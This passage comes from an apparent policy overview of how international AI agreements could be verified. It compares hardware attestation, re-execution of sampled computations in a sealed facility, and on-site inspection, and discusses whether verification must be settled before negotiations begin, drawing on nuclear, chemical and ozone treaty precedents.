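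| Attestation by trusted hardware | The chip's maker and suppliers, and that nobody has altered the chip | Weights and data, if the chip is secure | Possible replacement of chips without the right features | Some features on sale; purpose-built chips six to ten years away |
| Re-execution in a secure facility | Its own equipment and the guards | Everything except an agreed result | Target of less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, ideally less than 1% | A design that can use existing components |
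| On-site inspection | The inspectors, and staff who answer questions honestly | Less, since inspectors enter the site | About 230 inspectors worldwide in Shavit's estimate | Possible now for buildings and staff; snapshots need new chip software |

In attestation, a chip signs a statement about the software it is running, and an outsider checks the signature with the manufacturer's key. *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that modern processors and some AI chips can already do this. In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple favoured hardware partly because zero-knowledge proofs required far too much computation for AI. FlashProve has appeared since then, and a provider can now limit the computation by proving only a small sample of its answers. Their objection still applies to training large models.

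The main weakness of attestation is that the party under suspicion owns the chip. Shavit reports that hardware-security experts generally believe an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat these protections, though probably not without visible damage. A state would also have to trust a foreign manufacturer. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider this a serious obstacle because only a few companies control the designs. The manufacturer may be trustworthy enough for a customer who only wants to know which model answered.

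Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes a design for rival states that does not require both sides to trust the same digital device. Devices on the network cables hash the data that passes between servers, and the operator stores the data. The verifier later picks random samples, which the operator loads into a sealed facility with no outside connection. Computers there repeat the computations, compare the results and release only an answer in an agreed format. The facility could also run a program that looks for forbidden uses of an approved model, which a proof about the weights alone would miss. Cankaya treats zero-knowledge proofs as the backup, to adopt if they mature and become the better choice.

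This design needs permanent physical security, because either side might tamper with the equipment. It also needs a procedure for false alarms, because a mismatch can come from cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray that flips a bit. If the verifier treats every mismatch as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse, but if it excuses them all, a cheater can blame malfunctions. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' proofs would have the same problem, since hardware errors can make an honest run fail.

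On-site inspection is the most familiar method. Russia allowed random American inspections of its missiles under the START treaties. Inspectors can count chips and question staff, but Shavit points out that training a beneficial model looks the same from outside as training a dangerous one. Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new technology, and Baker and colleagues consider them the quickest methods to set up. Both may fail if only a few loyal people know about a violation.

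### Whether verification must come before negotiations

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that a method of verification must exist before negotiations begin, or states will not have the option of a credible agreement. They point out that the credibility of past treaties usually rested on compliance arrangements negotiated at the same time. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the IAEA keeps account of nuclear material and inspects sites, and the Chemical Weapons Convention provides for inspections of declared facilities. They cite the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, as the counterexample because it has no verification regime. Baker and colleagues add that verification matters for AI because a state that limits itself while its rivals secretly continue could fall behind them.

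The same history shows that states can strengthen verification later. The IAEA's environmental sampling dates from a 1997 protocol, 27 years after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect. States added a non-compliance procedure to the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances in 1992, five years after they agreed to report their own figures. Shavit also warns that very strict verification can make states less likely to comply. An AI agreement would therefore need some workable checks from the start, but probably not a finished proof system.

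Cankaya's design would allow such a sequence because it separates recording evidence from evaluating it. States could begin by hashing network traffic and replaying samples in a sealed facility. If zero-knowledge proofs of training later became practical, the operator could use them to prove statements about the old records, provided it had kept the hashed data.
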